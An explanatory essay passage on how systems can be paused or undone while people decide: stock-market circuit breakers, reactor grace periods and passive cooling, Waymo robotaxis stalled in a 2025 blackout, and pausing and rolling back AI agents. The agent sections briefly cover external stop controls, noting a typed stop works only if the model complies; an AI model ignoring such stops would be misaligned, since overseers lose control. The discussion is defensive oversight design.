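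The exchanges adopted a rule in 1988 for halting trading after large price falls. The rule now stops trading in all stocks and stock options for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the index is down 13%, and for the rest of the day if it is down 20%. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start in the last 35 minutes of trading.

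Exchanges have moved these thresholds several times, usually after a halt that looked needless or a crash that the rule missed. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchange representatives and industry advisers, gives the history. On 27 October 1997 a 4.54% fall in the Dow stopped trading for 30 minutes, though the index had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Prices dropped again after the restart, and 24 minutes later a second halt closed the market for the day. The exchanges then raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% in a few minutes without triggering a halt, and the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%.

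Single stocks have their own halts. Under the first version, approved by the regulator in June 2010, trading in a stock stopped for five minutes on all American markets if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The system that replaced it sets a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) gives the width as 5%, 10% or 20% for most stocks, depending on the price. If the best quotes stay beyond the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. These pauses are common in a crisis. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that they affected more than 28% of the stocks on the two main American exchanges in March 2020, compared with 1.4% in January.

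### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. that day, a fund manager's computer program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. It was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the sales for about nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Few other buyers were left, and the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves.

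By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that all longer-term investors together had net sales of about 80,000 contracts since 2:32 and purchases of about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling then eased, buyers came in and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, by then into a rising market.

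CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with the recovery because traders had used it to enter, change and cancel orders. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause. Still, the timing suggests that the pause helped, especially as the seller who had started the trouble kept selling throughout. But five seconds is far too short for a person to investigate anything. The pause seems to have worked by breaking a loop in which each program's sales set off the next program's, so it is poor evidence that halts improve human judgement.

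The halt also covered only futures. Buyers for individual stocks were disappearing around the same time, and a few stocks traded at one cent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some stocks under a rule that no other exchange had. Regulators suspected that this made matters worse, according to Euromoney's *FX comment*. The likely reason is that sellers could send their orders to other exchanges, where there were even fewer buyers. An exchange that slows trading when others don't has much the same problem as the manager who waits alone.

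### Can a halt cause the rush it is meant to prevent?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold for a halt seems to pull the price towards it. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, credit Avanidhar Subrahmanyam (1994) with a pioneering model of it. In his model, some investors have to trade, for example because they need cash. When a halt looks likely, they all bring their trades forward to the same period, when fewer people are ready to take the other side. This moves the price further and makes the halt more likely.

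Suppose selling now costs such an investor 1%, because buyers are scarce, and being shut out of the market would cost her 5%. She sells early if she thinks the chance of a halt is above 20%, and her sale makes a halt more likely for everyone else.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) presents a model in which a magnet effect occurs without panic or forced sales. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast a stock's dividend will grow. While the market is open, the stock's price is the average of what each group thinks it is worth, weighted by the group's share of total wealth. If optimists with 90% of the wealth value the stock at $100 and pessimists with the other 10% value it at $80, it trades at $98.

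The optimists borrow to hold more stock than they could otherwise afford, which is safe only if they can sell when bad news arrives. They can't sell while the market is closed, so they must give up their borrowed positions before it closes, and the price has to fall to the pessimists' $80. Optimists who see this coming sell earlier, so prices fall and become more volatile as they near the threshold. The gap between $98 and $80 also explains why, oddly, a circuit breaker in the model adds most to volatility when pessimists own little. Chen and colleagues warn regulators against choosing a threshold using data from years without halts, because the rule itself will make large falls more frequent.

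Once the market shuts in this model, it stays shut until the last trading date, which the paper suggests thinking of as the end of the day. An investor facing a 15-minute halt has much less to fear, so the model is a better guide to the American 20% rule than to the 7% rule.

For the published version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) compared the theory with E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that as this distance shrank, trading increased, sharp drops became more likely, and volatility rose at an accelerating rate. These results fit the model, but large falls tend to be turbulent anyway, so the pattern does not by itself show how much of the turbulence the rule caused.

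Sifat and Mohamad found the wider evidence inconsistent. Market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers have studied single stocks or futures instead, and many early studies used daily prices, which cannot show what happened in the minutes before a halt.

### China in January 2016

China introduced a rule for market-wide trading halts in January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese stocks, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5%, then reached the 7% threshold seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached both thresholds again, which closed the market 30 minutes after it opened, and the regulator suspended the rule that day.

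Those seven minutes are the best real example of a magnet effect. Once trading resumed, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had good reason to sell immediately. In the United States, by contrast, the index has to fall another six percentage points after a 7% halt to cause the next one, which also lasts only 15 minutes.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility and speculation. Individual investors dominate the Chinese market, and the study offers its findings to regulators in emerging economies. Chinese shares kept falling later in the month without the circuit-breaker rule, so the rule was not the only cause of the selling.

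According to Vereckey, Hui Chen's explanation is that the 5% threshold was too tight for a market where ordinary news moves prices a lot. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) shows the same problem in a simulation of AI trading agents. In an hour with no shock, an automatic halt set at three standard deviations stopped 400 agents running on DeepSeek's model 0.6 times on average. Raising the threshold to five cut that to 0.2. Agents running on Google's Gemini moved the price more, because they bought whenever it dipped, and the same settings stopped them 2.4 and 1.5 times an hour. A threshold that suits one set of traders can therefore be much too sensitive for another.

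### The four American halts of March 2020

As Covid-19 spread, American exchanges halted the whole market four times in ten days, each time at the 7% threshold. The MWCB Working Group's report contains these figures for the S&P 500:

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
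| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The Working Group concluded that there was no magnet effect because the index fell past 7% after each restart and then stopped short of 13%. This is a weak argument about the 7% threshold, because the theory concerns what traders do before a halt, and the price at which the market settles afterwards is little evidence of that. The group also cites 11 March, when the index fell 6.07% and turned back without a halt, but that is only one day.

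Three of the four halts are poor tests in any case, because they came within six minutes of the opening bell, after the selling had happened overnight. Connault (2020), who worked for the exchange IEX, found that a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was already down 7% at about 9:10 on 9 March. The official index didn't show that fall until 9:34 because many of its stocks had not yet traded. Prices slid towards the threshold during normal trading only on 18 March, over about two hours.

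Kodres thought that the price falls accelerated as they neared the threshold and saw this as a sign of the magnet effect, though she admitted that it was difficult to compare with a market that hadn't been halted. The exchanges' trade group, the World Federation of Exchanges, reached the opposite conclusion in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers tracked the returns, volatility and order flow of stocks just inside and just outside the cutoff for the S&P 500 before and after each halt. They found that traders held back from aggressive trading right before the halts. After trading resumed, returns steadied, selling pressure eased and prices carried more information.

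Stocks inside and outside the index behaved alike, so index funds were probably not driving the results. But the exchanges had halted both groups, so comparing them can't rule out that prices would have steadied after the 7% fall even without a halt.

Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, tried to address this problem with a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change around the event to remove whatever would have happened anyway. They found that the halts raised volatility and the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, immediately after the market reopened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite the initial volatility.

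The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, reports that the federation's researchers also found wider spreads after the halts. In the Working Group's data, quotes were more volatile than usual on all four days, then settled soon after the reopening auctions. A few minutes of unstable trading followed by calmer trading would fit all of these findings. Whether the market needed the halts is still in dispute. Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as prices approached the thresholds, and thinks trading would probably have been fine without them.

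There is more data on halts in single securities. Guillaumie and colleagues, at the European Union's markets regulator, studied halts between April and December 2016 in a sample of 10,000 securities. After a halt, volatility was significantly lower and spreads were wider, and the halts did not harm the process by which prices absorb information. They also distinguish price swings caused by traders without new information from swings that follow real news. A halt can bring in buyers to correct the first kind, but it can only postpone the second. The crash of May 2010 was largely of the first kind, while the swings of March 2020 followed real news about the pandemic, so 15-minute halts could only postpone them.

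### Who uses the fifteen minutes?

These studies measure prices and orders, so they cannot show whether anyone made a better decision because of a halt. Connault observes that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction, so the length must be for people's benefit. In the data for 9 March, he found moments when many orders disappeared together while nothing else was happening, which might mean that a person had stepped in. This evidence is weak, and he leaves the question for traders to answer.

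A halt might attract buyers even if nobody changes their mind. In a crash, an investor who thinks a stock is cheap at $50 can't be sure what the price will be when an order reaches the exchange. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein argued in 1991 that this uncertainty keeps informed buyers away. A halt followed by an auction reduces the uncertainty, because buyers can see roughly what price they would pay before they commit.

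Clearing houses have the clearest use for the time. Kodres points out that a pause lets them check whether their members can still pay and call for more collateral from those who are losing money. This is a kind of human oversight, and it directly addresses the fear of insolvency that froze lending in 1987.

### Auctions ten times a second

Halts deal with emergencies, but traders also lose by being slow on ordinary days. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so one always comes first, even if only by a nanosecond. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) calls this a flaw in market design.

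Suppose the price of the E-mini jumps in Chicago. A firm in New York has offered to sell a fund that tracks the same index, and its offer is now outdated, so it rushes to cancel. If nine equally fast rivals rush to buy at the old price, the firm loses the race nine times in ten, although everyone saw the same public news. It covers such losses by quoting wider spreads, and all ten firms keep spending money on faster connections.

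Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions instead. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and then matches them all at one price. Rivals who want an outdated offer then compete on price instead of speed, bidding the price up to the new value. Being faster helps only if the news arrives just before the auction. With a 100-millisecond interval, a lead of 100 microseconds matters for a thousandth of the time.

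The auction that ends a trading halt works the same way. Connault found that just before the restart on 9 March 2020, bids for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index were as high as $205 and offers as low as $187, with about 25,000 shares on each side overlapping around $193. In continuous trading, those orders would have matched at various prices, depending on which arrived first.

Batch auctions don't give people time to think. Budish (2016) notes that a tenth of a second is long for a computer, but if auctions ran that often, a manager who deliberated for 15 minutes would miss 9,000 of them. Even the one-second interval suggested by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) would be too short. The auctions remove the reward for being slightly faster. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that the auctions would also make small flash crashes less likely,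 because more buy and sell orders would be waiting.

### What a halt depends on

American halts have worked best where one binding rule applied to everyone. In March 2020 a single signal stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks. CME did not receive that signal automatically, so its staff halted futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which about 4,400 contracts traded. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

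Halting only part of a market can be worse than a minute's delay. On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused more than 1,200 stocks and funds one by one, which seemed to do little to stop the fall in prices, according to Bourgaize Murray in *Revisiting Circuit Breakers in the Wake of Black Monday*. However, a formal halt is not always needed on every venue. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a European security's main exchange halted it, trading almost stopped on other venues where it was still allowed, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver complains that the coordinated rules in the United States still do not apply outside regular hours.

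Traders also need to know when the market will reopen. Guillaumie and colleagues warn that uncertainty about the length of a halt can discourage the buyers it is supposed to attract. The American exchanges fix the length in advance and rehearse the procedure, and according to a 2022 SEC document, they must analyse every market-wide halt afterwards. Since October 2020, index futures have reopened five minutes before stocks to give traders a reference price.

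Finally, a halt does little harm only if what people hold keeps most of its value while they cannot trade it. A share is still a claim on the same company after 15 minutes. An investor who has borrowed heavily, or who needs cash that afternoon, loses more from being unable to sell, and a closure until the next day gives many more people a reason to rush to sell beforehand, as it did in China. For the online shop with the failed database, a halt would not stop the losses, because customers would keep leaving while the engineer read the logs.

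## How do engineers keep a system safe while people decide?

Stopping a machine gives people time to think only if the machine does no harm while stopped. A crane can usually be stopped safely. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives the example of a crane driver who hears an alarm while moving a load. Few things can go wrong, and the right response to all of them is to stop.

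An airliner can't stop in the air, so if an engine fails, the crew has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. Designers therefore make sure the plane can fly on the other engine alone, and regulators limit how far a twin-engined airliner may fly from the nearest suitable airport, often to three hours on one engine. Engineers call such a system fail-operational because it must keep working after a fault, whereas a crane, which can stop, only has to be fail-safe. The crew still gets time to decide, but the airline has to pay for spare capacity.

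A nuclear reactor falls between the two. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat, at first about 6% or 7% of full power. Without cooling, the fuel melts. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded the generators that powered their cooling, and three cores melted. A reactor's safe state is therefore shutdown with cooling, and the cooling has to work for days.

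### The first half hour of a reactor accident

German rules have long required automatic systems to manage the first 30 minutes of a reactor accident, so that operators don't have to act sooner. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the association of Western European nuclear regulators use the same figure. If a design needs an operator to act earlier, the association wants a justification, clear written procedures and regular practice in a full simulator.

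The reasoning is that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident starts, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand what has happened. ONR acknowledges that the 30 minutes do not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The figure is meant to make designers build safety systems big enough to run unaided for that long.

Suppose a pipe leaks, and a backup pump must start within 50 minutes of the alarm to keep the fuel covered. The operators get the first 30 minutes to work out what is wrong. If starting the pump takes eight minutes, they finish at minute 38 with 12 to spare. If the pump had to start by minute 35, they would be too late, and the designer would have to automate the pump or install a larger water tank, which would give the operators more time to decide.

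The American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, allows more time for rarer events, which are harder to recognise. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give the times from its 1994 edition, where n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch:

| Expected frequency at one reactor | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act |
|---|---|---|
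| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n |
| Once in 100 to 1,000,000 years | 20 | 5 + n |

An action with one manipulation therefore takes 7, 14 or 26 minutes. Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean reactor designer, think a flat 30 minutes is too cautious. Korean safety analyses of one kind of pipe break assume that nobody intervenes for 30 minutes, although American regulators accept 10 minutes for the plant on which the Korean design is based. Assuming the longer delay makes the calculated accident more severe and reduces the calculated safety margin.

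The shorter times come from simulator measurements made in 1984, but their basis is open to question. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000) reports that in 1995 the committee, which advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), opposed relying on the standard because it could not review the technical basis. The standard's current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), covers methods for calculating and validating the time manual actions need.

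NRC's *Item B-17*, an analysis of whether to automate more safety actions, gives some rough numbers for the benefit of waiting. It assumes that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later on, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. It calls the uncertainties in these figures very large. On these figures, automatic controls are more reliable than operators even later in an accident, but only for actions that a designer foresaw. Operators have to handle the rest, and they do it better after the early period.

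ONR's principles also restrict what operators can do in the meantime. Operators can start a safety system early, or step in if it fails, but they must not be able to switch off one that is working correctly and still needed. This guards against mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island in 1979, when operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency cooling within minutes of its automatic start, and about half the core melted. The rule briefly takes away a person's power to override the machine, which is acceptable because the machine is only shutting the reactor down and cooling it. If the alarm was false, the plant mostly loses some electricity sales.

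Plant owners have sometimes tried to give operators jobs that automatic systems used to do. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) describes how the Salem plant in New Jersey changed the way its crews switched emergency cooling to a new source of water, which had taken more than ten manual steps. The owner assumed that crews would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small pipe break. NRC inspectors found too little evidence that this was enough time, partly because the plant's simulator could not reproduce the failure of an important valve.

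### Three days without operators or outside power

Newer reactors extend the half hour to three days. Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, cools itself mainly by gravity, evaporation and the tendency of hot fluids to rise. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, such passive systems should work for 72 hours without operators or support from outside the plant. They have no pumps, and batteries power any valves that need electricity.

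After a shutdown, hot water from the reactor rises through a heat exchanger and heats the water in a large tank until it eventually boils. The steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment vessel and runs back into the tank, while more water trickles down the outside of the steel and evaporates into a rising current of air. According to Westinghouse's published timeline, the reactor reaches a safe shutdown condition after 36 hours with no operator action. The fuel is then still giving off half a percent of full power, or about 17 megawatts, so the cooling has to continue. After 72 hours, the staff may need to refill the water or start ordinary pumps.

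Gravity and small differences in density push water with much less force than a pump does. NRC staff worried that valves might stick under such low pressure, and that engineers had little experience operating these systems. Design changes and tests reduced these doubts but didn't remove them, so the NRC also oversees some of the ordinary powered equipment that serves as a backup.

Three days is long enough to bring in generators, fuel for them and people who know the plant. The cooling system keeps the reactor fuel from melting while people find out what broke and decide how to end the accident.

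### How a driverless car waits for advice

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, its software is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which usually means parking at the roadside. Often the car needs only advice. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, has remote staff who answer questions from its cars but do not steer them, and the software can reject their suggestions. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is enough only if few cars need help at once.

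On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

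Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself, and Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. The transportation authority, SFCTA, describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, apparently because it mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

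A small share of the stops did serious damage. According to SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one caller was on hold for 53 minutes.

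It is cautious for one self-driving car to wait two minutes at a junction where the traffic lights are out, but when hundreds do so on the same evening, they block traffic, emergency crews and one another. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, in which the cars waited as designed and the company could not respond to their requests fast enough.

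In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also sees a problem with the definition of a safe stop, or "minimal risk condition". He argues that the industry standard sets no minimum for this condition, so a car that halts in a live traffic lane might qualify. If a car simply waits there for advice, he would classify it at a lower level of automation, because it still depends on a person to get it out of trouble. He also suspects the jams were hard to clear because the software treats each car as independent, when one car might have to move before another can.

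Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests, and its staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out. A Waymo manager told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). In effect, staff make one decision for the region instead of one for each junction. This should prevent a similar backlog, but if the software misreads a junction, no person will check it.

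### Stopping in the wrong place

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes another that had tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and said they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps Waymo took after similar incidents in May.

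Stopping safely is harder on a freeway. A car that can't interpret its surroundings can usually pull over at low speed on a city street, but on a freeway there is fast traffic behind it, and inside a closure there are workers and machinery around it. Remote assistance may not help, because a car requests it only when its software detects a problem, and software that misclassifies a closure as open road may not detect one. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven driverless-vehicle companies, identifies a related weakness. Several companies told the senator that a car that loses contact with its remote staff will typically pull off the road, which assumes that it can get there without their advice.

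The suspension allowed time for a decision with fairly little disruption. Waymo extended it to all five areas where it offered freeway rides, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, but its cars kept working on city streets. The company could therefore look for the fault, and the regulator could insist on a correction, without shutting down the whole service.

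### Pausing an AI agent halfway through a task

A safe state must be reachable from every condition in which the system operates, last longer than people take to respond, and not depend on the component that failed. The AP1000's cooling meets the last two requirements well, since it runs for three days without outside power. A Waymo car waiting at a dark junction met neither, because it was in the way within minutes and could not move until an overloaded support team answered. The team's link to the car could have failed too. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that an earthquake or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

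An AI agent can fail all three requirements. Suppose the online shop's agent is replacing a damaged table of orders. It blocks changes to the old table, copies the undamaged records into a new one, deletes the old table and puts the new one in its place. An engineer can safely pause the agent while it is still reading logs, but if she pauses it just after the deletion, the shop has no working order table and every customer who tries to pay gets an error.

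The shop can fix this by defining checkpoints where stopping is harmless and making "pause" mean "continue to the next checkpoint, then stop". But an engineer who pauses an agent because she distrusts it will not want it to continue even briefly. It is safer to leave the dangerous steps to the database software, which can group several changes into a transaction and apply either all of them or none. If the agent stops partway through, the database cancels the transaction and keeps the old table.

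The pause also has to last until somebody responds. Say the shop stores incoming orders in a queue while the table is blocked, and the queue has room for 12,000 orders. At 40 orders a minute, it fills in five hours. That is enough if an engineer responds within 30 minutes. But if the agent stops at midnight and nobody looks until eight, the shop starts turning customers away at five in the morning. The shop can build a longer queue, as a reactor designer installs a larger tank, or pay somebody to be on call. Other time limits are easier to overlook: the agent's login may expire, or the nightly backup may overwrite the last good copy of the records.

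When the failed component is the agent itself, the hardest requirement to meet is independence from it. A typed instruction to stop works only if the model follows it, so the engineer needs a control outside the agent, such as a switch that cancels its passwords or cuts its access to the database. The alert that summons her must also reach her without passing through the system that has broken down. The shop could also adopt the rule from reactor control rooms and let any employee pause the agent, but allow only someone who has examined the problem to restart it.

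A pause that is safe in one shop may cause trouble if thousands of shops use the same agent and cloud provider. An outage at the provider could stop all the agents at once, and no support team could clear the queue of approval requests in time. The agents' supplier could prepare for this as Waymo now does for power cuts, by having a person approve a few routine repairs once for the whole outage. The supplier would have to choose repairs that are safe in every shop, because one mistaken approval would affect all of them.

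## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

If the online shop's engineer can reverse what the agent does, the agent can act at once and she can check its work afterwards. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running AI agents, calls this "post-facto validation". The design relies on being able to undo an action and on limiting the damage the agent can do. If a service has no undo, the software around the agent can sometimes add one, for example by saving a copy of an email before deleting it.

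This only works if the action is reversible and if someone notices the mistake while it still is.

### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected system exactly to its earlier state. For example, if an agent overwrites a product description, an engineer can restore the old text from a saved copy. Compensation offsets the agent's action with a second action, without erasing the first. If the agent charges a customer twice, the shop can refund one payment, but the customer will still have been short of money for a few days.

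The usual way to restore a system is from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its state at one moment. But a checkpoint of the agent's own machine does not cover other companies' systems. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a report of its changes on its own machine. Restoring the checkpoint removes the report but leaves the database changed.

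Their software takes checkpoints of the local files and running programs, and it passes the agent's database requests through a program that saves the old values before they change. To roll back, it restores the checkpoint and then reverses the remote changes one by one. It also gives the agent a description of the restored state, because the agent's history would otherwise list changes that no longer exist. In tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to task time, so speed is hardly a reason to leave it out. Yet *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, calls rollback "the rarest capability".

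Preparing a reversal for each step is a much older idea, and people first used it to shorten waits. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with database jobs that run for hours. A database normally locks the records that such a job touches until the whole job is finished, and everyone else who needs them has to wait. They proposed splitting the job into steps, T1 to Tn, each of which releases its records as soon as it is done. Each step has a compensating step, C1, C2 and so on. Either all the steps succeed or, if the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

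T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

A job built this way is called a saga. For an order at the shop, the steps might be to reserve the item, charge the card and book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the card and then releases the item.

Garcia-Molina and Salem use an airline booking to show why a compensating step must reverse only the original step's change, rather than restore the old value. Suppose a flight has 100 reservations, the agent adds one, and other customers then add five, making 106. Restoring the figure to 100 would erase the other customers' five bookings, so the compensating step has to subtract one, leaving 105. Because the records are open to everyone between steps, other people may also act on a half-finished job before anyone reverses it.

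When several AI agents are changing the same records at once, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). Checkpoints can also cause mistakes. If an agent pays an invoice, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the payment, it may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several systems that guard against such repeats by recording which effects have reached the outside world, but none of them removes the need to sort out those effects afterwards.

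*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) argues that how easily an agent can change course depends on what it has already done to the world. A more capable model would not help much, because better planning cannot unsend a delivered email. The remedy is to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancel function, or to move the irreversible steps to the end of the job. When something goes wrong, the paper recommends rolling back only as far as the first action that conflicts with the new instructions. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again and discarded far less finished work.

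### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools for AI agents, such as functions for editing a file or sending a message, into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing has changed | Act freely | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
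| Compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone | 115 |

Of the 536 tools, 21.5% are irreversible. Most only read information, however, and among the 203 that can change something, 57% are irreversible.

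An action is restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the agent already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Suppose the shop's agent sets the price of a $900 laptop to $90. The old price is in the log and the engineer is allowed to restore it, but if a customer has already bought one, correcting the price doesn't cancel the sale. A disclosure fails the last condition, so no backup can undo it, whether it revealed a customer's address or something far more dangerous.

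Waghmare and Sufi drafted the class labels with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the draft labels for 75 of the other 148. He rated 67 tools harder to undo than the draft did, and six easier. He confirmed 30 of the 34 sampled tools labelled irreversible but only one of the 31 labelled restorable. Because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved an AI's suggestions, his review isn't independent and can't show how many labels are wrong. It does suggest that people should be most suspicious of the "restorable" label, which means that an action can be fully undone and lets an agent act without asking.

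Their experiments give some reasons for the suspicion and show the airline problem recurring nearly forty years later. In one, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the file removed both the agent's edit and the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge, which compares the saved copy with both sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a similar database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row, and deleting the table destroyed the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a simple check would have reported a perfect recovery.

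Whether an action can be undone can also depend on details an agent is unlikely to know. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that held unsaved text and then reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor.

### A fifth of tools, under one percent of calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool) appeared to be irreversible, a far more reassuring figure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 calls made by agents on its public service.

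The figures differ largely because one counts tools and the other counts how often agents use them. For example, an agent might have five tools, of which only the one that emails customers is irreversible. That is a fifth of its tools, but if the agent reads and edits files 124 times for every email it sends, only 0.8% of its calls are irreversible.

The definitions also differ: Waghmare and Sufi generally label a tool by the most serious thing it can do, so a tool that changes database records counts as irreversible even if most of its uses are trivial, whereas Claude judged each call in its context. Anthropic's sample also leans towards easily reversed work. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and because Anthropic sampled calls and not whole jobs, a programming job with hundreds of small file edits counts for much more than a job that sends one payment. Anthropic's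 staff could not check Claude's judgements against the underlying data because of privacy rules, although they validated the method on internal data where they could.

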